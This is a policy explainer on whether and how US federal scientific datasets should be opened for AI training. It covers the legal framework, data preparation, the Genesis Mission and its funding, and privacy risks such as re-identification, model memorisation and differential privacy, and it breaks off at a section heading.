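# Should federal and federally funded scientific datasets be opened to AI developers for training?

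## How federal scientific data are opened, prepared and maintained

The US government collects or funds very large amounts of scientific data. Since 2025 it has been preparing them for training AI models under the White House's AI Action Plan (July) and the Energy Department's Genesis Mission (November). Supporters expect models trained on these data to speed up research in fields such as climate, medicine and materials. Critics say that the agencies are losing the staff who maintain the data, and that some of the data could reveal private information about people, strengthen rival states or help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

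Federal data are data that a federal agency collects or owns, such as the weather records of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Federally funded data are data that universities, companies and other grantees produce with federal money. One example is OpenTopography, a collection of laser-scanned terrain maps that two universities and a research consortium run with support from the National Science Foundation (NSF). An agency can publish its own data, but it usually has to rely on grant conditions to make grantees publish theirs.

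Training a model on a dataset also differs from having a finished model search it. In training, a developer adjusts the model's parameters using the data. In a search, the model looks up a figure when a user asks for it. If an agency later corrects the figure, a search returns the new one, but a model trained on the old one keeps whatever it learned until someone retrains it. The agency also can't remove the data from a trained model by closing the website. Much official advice on "AI and open data" is about searching and only partly applies to training.

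### Four kinds of access

Anyone can download open data without asking permission. NOAA has stopped updating its list of US weather and climate disasters that cost at least $1 billion, but the list for 1980 to 2024 is still online, according to the *Federal Data Terminations Tracker*, dataindex.us' record of federal datasets that agencies have ended since January 2025.

Agencies release controlled-access data only to users and for purposes they have approved. For example, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) controls access to the genetic records of the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed families from a Massachusetts town since 1948.

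In a secure research environment, approved users analyse data inside a locked computing system without receiving a copy, and only reviewed results can be taken out. The main federal example is the network of Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, where researchers can work with individual answers to the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly household survey. The Census Bureau and its partners manage more than 35 of these centres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Federal Data* (2026). Applicants must have a statistical purpose, show that their project requires confidential data, and accept the legal duties of a sworn Census employee. A decision normally takes 12 to 24 weeks. These terms suit an economist estimating a wage gap much better than a company training a model. The trained model would itself be a result taken out of the system,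 so reviewers would have to judge whether anyone could extract personal records from it.

None of these routes covers classified or proprietary data. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories hold measurements, many of them classified, from the 1,054 nuclear tests that the United States carried out between 1945 and 1992. The boundary is less clear for unclassified work. *Data Readiness for Scientific AI at Scale* (Brewer, Widener and colleagues, 2025) lists access restrictions among the obstacles to training on fusion data. One of the main sources of fusion data is DIII-D, an experimental reactor in San Diego that a private company operates for the Energy Department.

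### The rules and where they stand

The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, or Evidence Act, became law in January 2019 and sets agencies' basic duty to publish data. Its second title, the OPEN Government Data Act, requires agencies to list their data assets, put the public ones into machine-readable form and describe them in a federal catalogue, Data.gov. Oderinwale and Longpre (2024), in *Future and AI-Ready Data Strategies*, quote the legal definition of an open asset. It must be machine-readable, available in an open format, based on an open standard, and free of restrictions on reuse other than intellectual property rights. The definition does not depend on who reuses the data or why. An AI company can therefore already train on most of what agencies have published as open data, and the main unresolved question for those data is who will prepare and maintain them.

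The default has wide exceptions. An agency may list a dataset without ever releasing it. It may also redact parts of the list under the Freedom of Information Act's nine exemptions, which cover national defence, trade secrets and some law enforcement records, among other things. The Congressional Research Service points out that the statute specifies when agencies must add data to the catalogue but not whether or how they may remove data, and that it does not require agencies to keep earlier versions.

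Confidential data held by statistical agencies fall under the Act's third title, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 (CIPSEA). Its "presumption of accessibility" requires other agencies to give their data to statistical agencies for developing evidence, as Rother explains in *Presumption of Data Access for Statistical Agencies and Units*, written for the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). An agency can refuse only if a statute forbids the sharing outright or expressly cites the exemption. The Census Bureau might, for example, use the presumption to obtain tax or benefit records to link with its surveys. The presumption does not directly give the public or AI developers access to the data.

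Section 3582 of Title 44 of the US Code is the part of CIPSEA that could matter to developers. It creates a separate duty to widen access to confidential data while protecting them. The section directs OMB to issue regulations that set common sensitivity levels, a matching level of access for each, and criteria for deciding whether an agency can make a less sensitive version of a dataset (CounselStack). Agencies would also have to assess the risks before any public release and publish the assessment. A group from eight agencies started a draft in 2022. In October 2024, *Expanding Secure Access to Confidential Data Assets* (Stefanou, 2024) described a version with five tiers: public access and four more restricted levels. In the draft, the risk of identifying someone is a matter of degree and depends on both the likelihood of identification and the harm that would follow.

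OMB issued one CIPSEA rule in October 2024, the Trust Regulation, which concerns the independence and credibility of statistical agencies. It has not yet issued the access regulations. On 12 August 2026, more than seven years after the Act became law, the Data Foundation (2026), a nonpartisan group that campaigns for better government data, still called them "long-pending". Meanwhile, researchers can apply for access through a common portal, and the Census Bureau is taking comments on its security requirements until September (The Census Project, *FRN on Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data*, 2026). But agencies still have no government-wide scale for judging which confidential datasets are safe enough to release in the reduced form that most AI developers would need.

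Neither title does much to open data that stay with grantees. In August 2022, Alondra Nelson, then acting head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), issued a memo that covers some of those data. The Nelson memo told agencies to make papers from federally funded research free to read on publication, and to release the data behind them at the same time unless privacy, law or a similar limit prevented it. Agencies had until the end of 2025 to put their policies into effect. It is unclear how far they still apply the memo in late 2026, and because it is guidance, an administration can drop it without Congress. Some agency policies don't depend on it, such as NIH's rule on managing and sharing data, which took effect in January 2023. Even if fully applied, the memo covers only data that support a published paper, which leaves out failed experiments and unpublished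 measurements that could be useful for training.

The Biden administration issued OMB's open-data guidance, M-25-05, on 15 January 2025, in its last week, and the Trump administration has kept the guidance's timetable. The guidance sets out how agencies are to carry out the OPEN Government Data Act. Its broad definition of a data asset includes a database that an agency has bought access to, even if a private party owns the contents. Agencies had to publish full inventories by 30 September 2026, with descriptions in a new standard format, and give a reason for each asset they keep closed. According to FedScoop's *A government data policy deadline is nearing* (2026), the council of agency chief data officers published a 78-page guide to the format only at the end of August. Its chair, Kirsten Dalboe, expected many agencies to miss the deadline and thought the cataloguing would probably never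 be complete.

Developers can learn from an inventory that a dataset exists. The Commerce Department's January 2025 guidance on generative AI and open data addresses whether machines can interpret it. Hoppe, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Ready Federal Statistical Data*, single out the guidance's advice to describe every variable in detail. They want agencies to move from "machine-readable" data, which a program can open, to "machine-understandable" data, which include enough context for a program to use them correctly. For example, a column headed "rate" becomes understandable once the file states that it gives seasonally adjusted unemployment as a percentage of the labour force. To test this approach, they propose asking chatbots for official figures before and after improving the descriptions of one or two data products. The test covers search, though good descriptions also help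 with training. Commerce presented its guidance as best practice, and it is unclear how closely its bureaus follow it as of late 2026.

### Making a dataset AI-ready

AI-ready data are data that a developer can train on without much further work. Brewer and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory treat readiness as a matter of degree. Their matrix sets five levels of readiness (raw, cleaned, labelled, feature-engineered and fully AI-ready) against five stages of processing (ingest, preprocess, transform, structure and shard). Sharding means splitting the data into many files that a large computer can read in parallel. A raw dataset has been through only the start of ingest. At each higher level, one more stage begins and the earlier ones become more thorough.

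The preparation of climate simulations from CMIP6 is one example. In this international project, modelling centres, several of them American and federally supported, ran comparable simulations of the Earth's climate. ClimaX, a foundation model for weather and climate (a large model that users can adapt to many tasks), was trained on more than ten terabytes of climate data. Brewer and colleagues describe the steps its developers took to prepare the CMIP6 files. Brewer and colleagues do not assign these steps to levels, but the steps fit the matrix closely.

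| Level | What the matrix requires | What this means for CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw | Acquire the data | Download each centre's files, on that centre's own grid |
| 2. Cleaned | Validate the files; begin to align them | Check for gaps and errors; start moving all the simulations to one grid |
| 3. Labelled | Enrich the metadata; standardise the grids; begin to normalise | Finish the common grid; record the name, unit and altitude of each variable |
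| 4. Feature-engineered | Finish normalising; extract the features the model needs | Put every variable on the same scale; select those the model will see and arrange them in arrays of one shape |
| 5. Fully AI-ready | Automate the earlier steps; split and shard the data | Separate training, validation and test sets; save them as many small binary files |

The common grid is necessary because one centre may report temperature for squares 100 kilometres wide and another for squares of 250, and the model needs values for the same places. Interpolation estimates them from the nearest points. Normalising deals with units. Air temperature is around 288 on the kelvin scale, while specific humidity near the ground is around 0.01, so without an adjustment the temperatures would swamp everything else. For each variable, the developers compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over the dataset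 and replace every value x with

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 1 then means one standard deviation above average, whatever the variable.

These steps involve choices. A coarse grid loses local storms, so a team that wants to predict floods may have to go back to the raw files. An agency therefore cannot prepare a dataset once for everyone, and the raw version has to stay available alongside the prepared one. CMIP6 is also an easy case, because simulations produce complete data in a known format. Fusion experiments produce noisy, often unlabelled sensor readings, and Brewer and colleagues cite a 2019 Energy Department workshop where participants reported that fusion scientists spend more than 70% of their time curating data. Health records also need anonymising.

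### Removals, staff and money

All of this work takes people, and data stewards object that the government is losing them. In June 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a science policy group, set up a Data Policy Institute under Denice Ross, a former US chief data scientist. The federation warned at the time of funding cuts, cancelled contracts, discontinued products, and layoffs that remove the knowledge that makes federal data usable. Applied to AI, the argument is that the government is inviting developers to use its data while dismissing the staff who understand it.

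The best-known figure for the losses, 3,000 datasets removed by the government in early 2025, is a poor one because it comes from the counter on Data.gov. The counter fell by about 3,000 entries in the administration's first weeks, but it changes whenever an agency reorganises its website. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* explains that these changes also made it rise by 6,000 in one month that spring and fall by 2,000 in the next. One survey can appear in it as hundreds of datasets.

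The federation's own count is stricter. It requires documentary evidence that an agency has ended a collection, or has ended a product that outsiders could not easily replace. By July 2026 it had 28 cases. The dataindex.us tracker, as updated on 5 October, listed 38 terminated datasets among its 375 entries, and most of the rest were smaller removals. The terminated datasets include the Demographic and Health Surveys, which had covered more than 90 poorer countries over four decades, and NOAA's catalogue of its own research projects. Hundreds of surviving datasets have lost variables, most often gender identity, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity. Statistical agencies retire products under every president, and the federation leaves out cases it considers routine.

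These removals matter less for AI training than the headlines suggest. Many of the confirmed cases are surveys and official tables, whereas scientific models learn mostly from physics and biology data. The Federation of American Scientists' *In Remembrance of Dearly Departed Federal Datasets* also notes that the historical data usually stay online. A developer can still train on an archive that ends in 2024, though the model will have no data from later years. But the count of removals may be too low for scientific data, because agencies generally have no legal duty to announce that they have stopped collecting data from satellites or sensors. The trackers therefore depend on agency websites, news reports and tips.

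Some data losses come from changes in how agencies protect privacy. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to two older methods, which are making published figures coarser and withholding them. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), from the Association of Public Data Users, reports that the order has indefinitely delayed the one-year results of the American Community Survey. The department said its aim was accuracy, but the association replies that newer methods often give more accurate figures than rounding does.

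The evidence on staff is stronger. Every year, the Data Foundation surveys federal chief data officers, whom the Evidence Act made responsible for their agencies' data. *Navigating Transition and Change* (Darris, 2026) reports that 57% of them had five or fewer full-time staff in 2025, up from 40% in 2024. A third had no contractors, about double the share of the year before. Nextgov's *Agency data leads worry about staff capacity to tackle statutory requirements* (2026) adds that about 40% of the 189 respondents, who included other data leaders, had lost six or more employees during the year, and that the share of chief data officers with at least 11 staff halved to 14%. In FedScoop's *Meet the former U.S. data chief taking the 'Lorax' approach to disappearing federal data* (2026), Ross says that this loss of capacity may be the hardest to recover from. That seems right, because replacing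 someone who knows why a sensor's readings jump in 2011 takes longer than reposting a file.

The best counterargument comes from the same survey, in which 61% of chief data officers rated themselves very or completely successful in their mission in 2025, up from 43% in 2024. Preparing data for AI and other new technologies had also become one of their top three priorities. Small teams may be choosing their work better. But these are self-ratings, and Darris also found that some officers doubted they could meet their legal duties. The share who engaged with the general public at least monthly fell from 40% to 29%, which is a bad sign for a programme that depends on outside users reporting errors.

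The administration agrees that the data need work. An OSTP report of August 2026, *Science: A New Golden Age*, states that much of the country's most valuable scientific data is inaccessible, uncurated or stuck in incompatible formats. NSF has announced that it will invest up to $100 million in a programme for "unlocking" the value of existing datasets, through awards of $2 million to $5 million and planning grants of up to $200,000. If all of the money went to full awards, it would pay for between 20 and 50 projects. Grantees can use it to write better metadata, combine datasets and build automated pipelines, all of which move a dataset up the matrix.

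The announcement mentions no funding for upkeep after an award ends. A team with $3 million can bring an ocean dataset to the top level, but the dataset will need more work as new measurements arrive, instruments change and users find mistakes. The Data Foundation's main reservation about the government's plans is that curation and documentation are ongoing costs. A second programme, Integrated Data Systems and Services, comes closer to covering them, because NSF will pay to operate national data systems as well as build them. NSF says it had no dedicated programme for this before. However, the programme supports shared platforms and does not specify who will maintain each dataset on them. Both programmes are also aimed mainly at the research community, while the shortage that the chief data officers describe is inside the agencies.

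## The plans to use the data for AI, and who supports them

### What the AI Action Plan recommends

The AI Action Plan treats scientific data as something countries compete over. It says other nations, including adversaries, have "raced ahead" in collecting such data, and calls for the United States to build the world's largest and best AI-ready scientific datasets. Its data recommendations include no budgets or deadlines. They appear in full in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the copy held by AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents.

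Two of them concern federally funded researchers. Agencies would require these researchers to disclose "non-proprietary, non-sensitive" datasets that AI models use during their research, and would consider the impact of a researcher's earlier datasets when reviewing new proposals.

The disclosure rule applies only to projects that have used an AI model, so a chemistry lab that ran thousands of reactions without one would have nothing to disclose, even if AI developers wanted its records. The plan also doesn't define "disclose", which could mean publishing a dataset or only naming it. The credit in grant review could affect more researchers, because it gives any researcher a reason to publish data. Preparing a dataset for others to use takes time that a scientist could spend on the next paper, and at present the paper usually does more for a career. But the plan doesn't specify how reviewers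 would measure a dataset's impact.

A third recommendation is for the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across agencies, to propose minimum quality standards for the biological, chemical, materials and physical data used in training. A standard might require every measurement to come with its unit and margin of error.

The plan proposes controlled access to restricted data rather than public release. NSF and the Energy Department would set up secure research environments for AI work on such data. NSF would also build an online portal through which the public and agencies could reach its National Secure Data Service, a demonstration project. The plan also calls for the overdue CIPSEA regulations. It refers throughout to "AI use-cases" and doesn't settle whether a trained model could leave a secure environment.

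The last recommendation would produce new data. The council would work with NIH, NSF and the departments of Agriculture, Energy and the Interior to explore a programme to sequence the whole genomes of organisms on federal lands, from every domain of life. The plan presents the results as training material for future biological foundation models. The recommendation is only to explore the programme, so it commits no agency to sequencing.

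### The Genesis Mission order

On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), an order that gives the Energy Department tasks with deadlines. The department must build the American Science and Security Platform, a single system that combines supercomputers, AI models, robotic laboratories and data. It must use federal datasets to train scientific foundation models and to build AI agents that test hypotheses.

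The department's first two tasks on data were due within 120 days, by 24 March 2026. It had to choose an initial set of data and models, and arrange to digitise and standardise them and record where they came from. It also had to plan how to bring in data from federally funded research, other agencies, universities and approved companies. The order tells the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to convene "relevant and interested" agencies and work out how to add suitable data, as far as the law and their budgets allow, but it doesn't compel other agencies to hand over data.

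The department must also write standard agreements with outside partners on using data and sharing models, and set policies on who owns, licenses and sells what the mission produces, including discoveries from experiments that AI directs. Users need vetting to "the highest standards", and partners must comply with classification, privacy and export-control rules. These tasks have no deadline, although the value of the data to a company depends heavily on them. The department was to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one national scientific challenge within 270 days, by 21 August 2026.

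Unlike the OPEN Government Data Act, the order provides for "secure access" through a platform with approved users. A dataset could therefore be available to the mission's partners but not to a start-up outside the mission.

Kratsios (2026) writes in *Science: A New Golden Age* that the American Science Cloud, part of the mission's infrastructure, will let the national laboratories distribute the department's AI-ready data to the wider research community. He also wants to pay and reward individual scientists for sharing data they would otherwise abandon, such as failed trials and records of laboratory procedures. The Nelson memo does not cover these kinds of data. They matter because a model trained only on successful recipes for a material has little basis for predicting which recipes will fail.

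In a budget memo attached to the report, Kratsios and OMB director Russell Vought instruct agencies to use their fiscal year 2028 budget requests to propose ways to make internal scientific datasets available, and investments that make them accessible for AI training. The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that research agencies had 90 days to submit action plans for the memo's priority practices. Congress would still have to provide any new money.

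### The first year

*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that by the mission's first anniversary, the Energy Department had unveiled the platform and made awards to teams working on the national challenges. About 15 agencies had joined. The Genesis Mission Consortium, through which companies, universities and philanthropies take part, had grown from about 40 organisations in July 2026 to around 70.

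Companies also have a large role in the research. The department required large teams applying for funding to include a private partner. In the first 278 team awards, companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026).

Preparing the data is going more slowly. Darío Gil, the Energy Department under secretary who runs the mission, told Wilkinson that making existing datasets AI-ready still requires "a huge amount of effort". Universities and nonprofits at a Data Foundation forum earlier in 2026 similarly concluded that the mission was a data challenge before it was an AI challenge. Cleaning decades of laboratory records takes longer than signing up partners, so the consortium's growth is a poor guide to how much data developers can now train on.

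### The case for using federal data

The best-known argument for the policy comes from biology. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on science and innovation policy, points out that Brookhaven National Laboratory, an Energy Department lab, began the collection that became the Protein Data Bank. This public archive holds the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold, the Nobel Prize-winning system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Each record pairs a sequence with a measured shape, so DeepMind could compare AlphaFold's predictions with the measurements and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the error.

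Kratsios says protein folding suited AI well because a protein could fold in a vast number of ways, decades of experiments had produced structured training data, and researchers had a shared test of progress, the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction. Teams in that competition predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so it is hard to succeed by memorising known answers.

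Few federal datasets meet all of these conditions. Weather records come close, because each forecast can be checked against the weather that follows. Old reactor reports fall well short, because there is no agreed way to score what a model learns from them. The Protein Data Bank was also already public when DeepMind began work on AlphaFold, so AlphaFold is better evidence for maintaining a public dataset over decades than for the claim that valuable data are still closed to the public.

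IFP considers producing datasets a clear strength of the Energy Department, which runs particle accelerators, powerful X-ray sources and other instruments that few companies could build. Industry leads in developing scientific AI models, so IFP advises the department to support a new model only where it adds something, such as openly released weights. IFP would also shorten the mission's list of 26 challenges, which range from fusion to digitising old nuclear records, to concentrate money and staff on fewer datasets. It expects laboratories and members of Congress to resist if their own projects lose out.

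The government holds some valuable data that AI developers cannot legally obtain. Ruxandra Teslo's separate proposal for IFP concerns the files that companies submit to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they test a drug or seek its approval. A full file is often 10,000 to 20,000 pages long and covers manufacturing, animal studies, clinical trials and correspondence with the agency. Small biotech companies have no archive of such files, but large drug companies can train AI on their own. Novo Nordisk, for example, reports that a model trained on its earlier reports cut the time needed to draft a clinical study report from 12 weeks to 10 minutes.

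The obstacle is the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, agencies can use it without showing that disclosure would cause a company substantial competitive harm. In one case, researchers requested the file on an HIV drug that its maker had abandoned more than 20 years earlier. They received 464 pages, with everything about manufacturing removed.

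Teslo's plan avoids the FDA altogether. When a biotech company goes bankrupt, a court can sell its assets, including the rights to its regulatory files. A fund with public or charitable money would buy non-exclusive rights, remove personal details and put the files in a searchable library. Because the fund buys from the failed company, the FDA discloses nothing and the exemption doesn't apply. Anyone who wants to revive the drug can outbid the fund. In one bankruptcy, two files sold for $25,000 each. Teslo uses that price to estimate the cost of 20 files for each of five types of drug:

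5 × 20 × $25,000 = $2.5 million

The legal route is ingenious, but the cost estimate is probably too low, because it is based on one sale and leaves out the lawyers and data engineers the plan also needs. A hundred full files could contain more than a million pages, which is plenty for a tool that helps companies draft and search documents. Predicting whether the FDA will approve a drug is harder, because 20 files give a model only 20 examples for each drug type, all from companies that failed. Some of those companies will have run out of money despite having a good drug, so the model could also wrongly associate drugs like theirs with failure. The plan is most convincing as a cheap way to build a reference library, and buying ten or so files first would show whether the estimated price is realistic.

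AI companies also support wider access. In a submission to OSTP on accelerating science, OpenAI named data access as one of four priorities, alongside AI skills, modern infrastructure and large-scale access to frontier AI systems for scientists. OpenAI trains models on data and sells access to those models. The terms of data access are therefore important, because OpenAI has a commercial interest in at least two of its four priorities.

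### What the public gets in return

Under the mission's current arrangement, the department expects consortium members to contribute computing power, AI tokens (units of paid model use), expertise or other in-kind support, according to IFP. In return, they get access to the department's data, expertise and infrastructure. At least 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, have signed memorandums of understanding. By October 2026, 11 partners had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the consortium. According to Wilkinson, Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million.

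IFP supports these partnerships but warns against "simply giving funds, data, or scientific expertise to industry". It wants agreements that let federally funded scientists use private computing and learn from the companies' engineers. It argues that public research could otherwise fall behind the firms it is helping. It also suggests systems that show each partner only some of the data or models, so that competitors can work on the same project without exposing trade secrets.

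A reasonable reply to the warning is that a company that trains on a federal dataset leaves it intact for everyone else. If the data are open, a rival or a university can train on them too, and the public may gain from better products even if the government receives nothing directly. DeepMind did not have to pay for the Protein Data Bank, and it published AlphaFold's predictions for free.

The reply is weaker when only partners can use the data, or when taxpayers have paid to prepare the data for one company's purpose. If a company trains a model on unpublished measurements from an Energy Department X-ray source, the government could ask for an open copy of the model or free use by federal scientists. It could also accept credits and let the company sell the model to the laboratories that made the measurements. The Genesis order allows any of these. It requires partnerships to "maximize public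 benefit" without defining the phrase, and it leaves ownership and licensing to later policies and agreements.

The Kratsios memo is somewhat clearer about models that agencies fund. It describes scientific foundation models as shared assets for the research community, developed before the stage at which companies compete. It sets no similar expectation for a model that a partner trains on federal data at its own expense.

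Outsiders may also struggle to judge whether $200 million in credits was a fair price for the data. The order requires a yearly report on the mission, including the scope and results of its partnerships, but the report goes to the president and need not list the datasets each company has used.

### Who pays

The headline sums describe different kinds of support, and some may overlap, so they don't add up to a single budget.

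| Amount | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than $5 billion | More than 15 agencies | Federal commitments announced in July 2026, including research awards |
| $2.5 billion | Companies | Computing, model access, tokens and other support, as of November 2026 |
| $320 million | Energy Department | Awards to develop the platform |
| $293 million | Energy Department | A funding round for teams working on the challenges |
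| $1.2 billion | White House request for 2027 | A new Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing |
| Up to $467.8 million | Senate draft for 2027 | Genesis-related work across three Energy Department offices |

The largest figure comes from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). How much of it is new money is disputed. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that on the day of the mission's July summit, lawmakers questioned Kratsios about cuts elsewhere, and he said that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027. If the total shrinks while Genesis grows, funding for other research must fall. Gil rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year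 In*.

According to IFP, most of the money in the earlier awards for the platform and the challenge teams came from the department's regular appropriations or from laboratories' discretionary funds. Some of it supports work that the department's Office of Science was already funding. Part of Genesis is therefore existing research under a new name, which helps explain the disagreement. This is not quite diversion, but it is less of an expansion than the headline suggests. The 2025 budget law did add $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work and $115 million for the agency that maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile.

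Wilkinson reports that both chambers of Congress have rejected the $1.2 billion request. The Senate's draft would still provide substantial support, but its ceiling covers work in three existing offices, so it isn't a direct counteroffer. The companies' pledges can't easily fill the gap in data funding, because computing credits don't pay data staff. In early December 2026 the department was operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires at midnight on 11 December.

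## Privacy limits and limits on foreign access

Some of the government's most valuable data describe people, unlike weather records and protein structures, which contain no personal information. In June 2026 NIH (2026) released data on more than 747,000 participants in All of Us, its study of volunteers from across the country. The release includes over 535,000 whole genomes linked to nearly 482,000 health records, and NIH calls it the largest database of its kind in the world. In October NIH (2026) announced that its Bio Genesis Mission will bring together existing biomedical datasets to help train models that predict how cells respond to disease and treatment. The announcement included no privacy or access terms.

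Personal data can leak from such datasets when someone identifies the person described in a record without a name, or when a model trained on the records reveals the data.

### Matching records to people

Before sharing health data, a hospital or university usually removes names, addresses and other direct identifiers. The remaining details can still be unique to one person. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, identified the governor of Massachusetts in a nameless set of hospital records by matching birth dates, sexes and ZIP codes with the voter roll, which listed those details alongside names.

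Genomes are harder to protect because the information that identifies people is also what researchers need. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (Nemecek, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier evidence. A few hundred genetic variants are enough to single out most people. A genealogy database that covers about 2% of a population can be used to identify nearly anyone in that population through a third cousin or closer relative, including people who have never taken a DNA test. Even summary statistics can reveal that a person's DNA is in a dataset. NIH restricted public access to summary results from genetic studies after researchers showed that they could detect a person who had contributed 0.1% of the DNA in a mixed sample.

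Most publicly known re-identifications are demonstrations by researchers, so there is little documented harm. But people can't change their genomes as they would a stolen password, and a re-identified genome also exposes information about their relatives.

### What trained models reveal

A good medical model will often guess a patient's next diagnosis without having memorised anything about that patient. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, found a way to distinguish memorisation from informed guessing. They trained small language models on the records of 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV, a collection of Boston hospital data built with NIH funding. Before training one of the models, they added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. Medical knowledge doesn't help predict a random label, so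 a model that recovers the labels must have memorised them.

The model's score was the probability that it ranked a random patient from group A as more likely to belong to group A than a random patient from group B. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recall scores 1. At its best point in training, the model scored 0.549 on patients in the training set and 0.500 on patients it had never seen, so it had memorised a little. A model deliberately overfitted to only 1,000 patients scored 1.000 on those patients.

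Stibbe and colleagues also tested the model without labels on patients with depression. They gave it just enough of each patient's history to make it unique, left out the diagnosis, and counted how often the model produced it. The model did so in 16.4% of attempts for patients in the training set and 16.8% for other patients, so being in the training set made no detectable difference. However, the prompts were short, and longer histories might have revealed more.

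Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested another model trained on MIMIC-IV with prompts of different lengths. Given only details such as age and sex, the model flagged nobody as having a sensitive condition. Given the first 50 codes from each patient's record, it flagged 202 people for mental health conditions, correctly in 72% of cases. Some such predictions are sound medicine, such as suspecting HIV from a very low count of certain immune cells. Others are harder to explain, as with a 48-year-old whose prompt mentioned little beyond falls and a short emergency visit, but for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts. The threat is limited because an attacker who has 50 codes from someone's medical record already knows a great deal about them.

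The results for genomic models are more worrying. Nemecek and colleagues further trained four models on 1,000 short DNA sequences, with 100 random ones planted among them. In the tests on real DNA, the largest model, Evo, reproduced every planted sequence, including those it had seen only once. Another model reproduced only about 12% to 15%, so the choice of model matters a lot. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the released version of Evo's successor, which was trained on more than 8.8 trillion letters of DNA. Of 888 groups of similar outputs, 85 matched long stretches of the training data, and 22 passed stricter checks. A very large training set therefore reduces memorisation but does not rule it out.

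Neither genomic study recovered an identifiable person's genome. They worked mostly with DNA from microbes and standard reference collections. The risk to small human datasets is inferred from these results and from the 1,000-patient model. The inference is reasonable because memorisation was strongest where the training sets were small.

A model can also do harm without reproducing a record. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) points out that if everyone in a training set had cancer, showing that someone's data were in the set can reveal that the person had cancer.

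### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much a published result or a trained model can reveal about one person. It does this by adding random noise. Let M be the noisy procedure, D a dataset, D′ the same dataset without one person's record, and S any set of possible results. M is differentially private with budget ε if, for every such pair of datasets, in either order, and every S,

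Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With a budget of 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the person's record as without it. Suppose an insurer thinks there is an even chance that a customer's record is in a cancer dataset. After seeing the result, the insurer can be at most about 73% sure, since odds of 1 to 1 can rise only to 2.7 to 1. If the insurer starts at 1%, the ceiling is about 2.7%. A budget of 10 would allow a factor of about 22,000, which barely limits what the insurer could learn.

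The guarantee covers one record at a time, which is a particular weakness for genomes because relatives share DNA. If four close relatives are in the dataset, the limit on what the result reveals about the four together is a factor of e⁴, or about 55.

The loss of accuracy depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose NIH publishes how many of 500 people carry a genetic variant. One person can change the count by at most 1, so with a privacy budget of 1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. That hardly matters if 100 people carry the variant, but the noise can be as large as a count of two. If NIH publishes counts for 1,000 variants, it has to split the budget, leaving 0.001 for each. The noise on each count then grows to about 1,400 people, nearly three times the number in the dataset. For the 535,000 genomes in All of Us, the same noise would be about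 0.3% of the total. More careful accounting can cut the noise several-fold if NIH accepts a tiny chance that the privacy guarantee fails, but small datasets still lose the most accuracy.

The same principle applies to training. The developer caps how far any one record can shift the model's parameters and adds noise to each update. Nemecek and colleagues cite a study in which this method protected models that predict traits from genomes but measurably reduced their accuracy. Noise therefore does the most damage to rare-disease datasets, which also most need protection.

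### What NIH lets developers keep

NIH restricts generative models trained on controlled-access genomic data as well as the data itself. In March 2025, NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* classified such models, including their parameters, as derivatives of the data. Approved users may train these models if NIH approves that use. They may share a model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep it after the project closes, although they can apply to renew the project. They also may not paste the data into a public chatbot.

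These terms rule out commercial products and openly released models. They also make it hard for other scientists to check a published result, since the model behind it may no longer exist. NIH's later *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) described the limits as a temporary pause and asked for technical ways to prevent leaks. The limits apply until NIH issues further guidance.

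NIH may also extend controlled access to more data. A draft policy from December 2025 (NIH, 2025) would require researchers it funds to control access to human genomic data and several other kinds, including measurements of gene activity and proteins. They could share these data openly only if participants explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement called for it. Data already shared could stay open. The draft could complicate the Bio Genesis Mission, because modeling human cells requires many of the same measurements.

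### The Privacy Act and linked records

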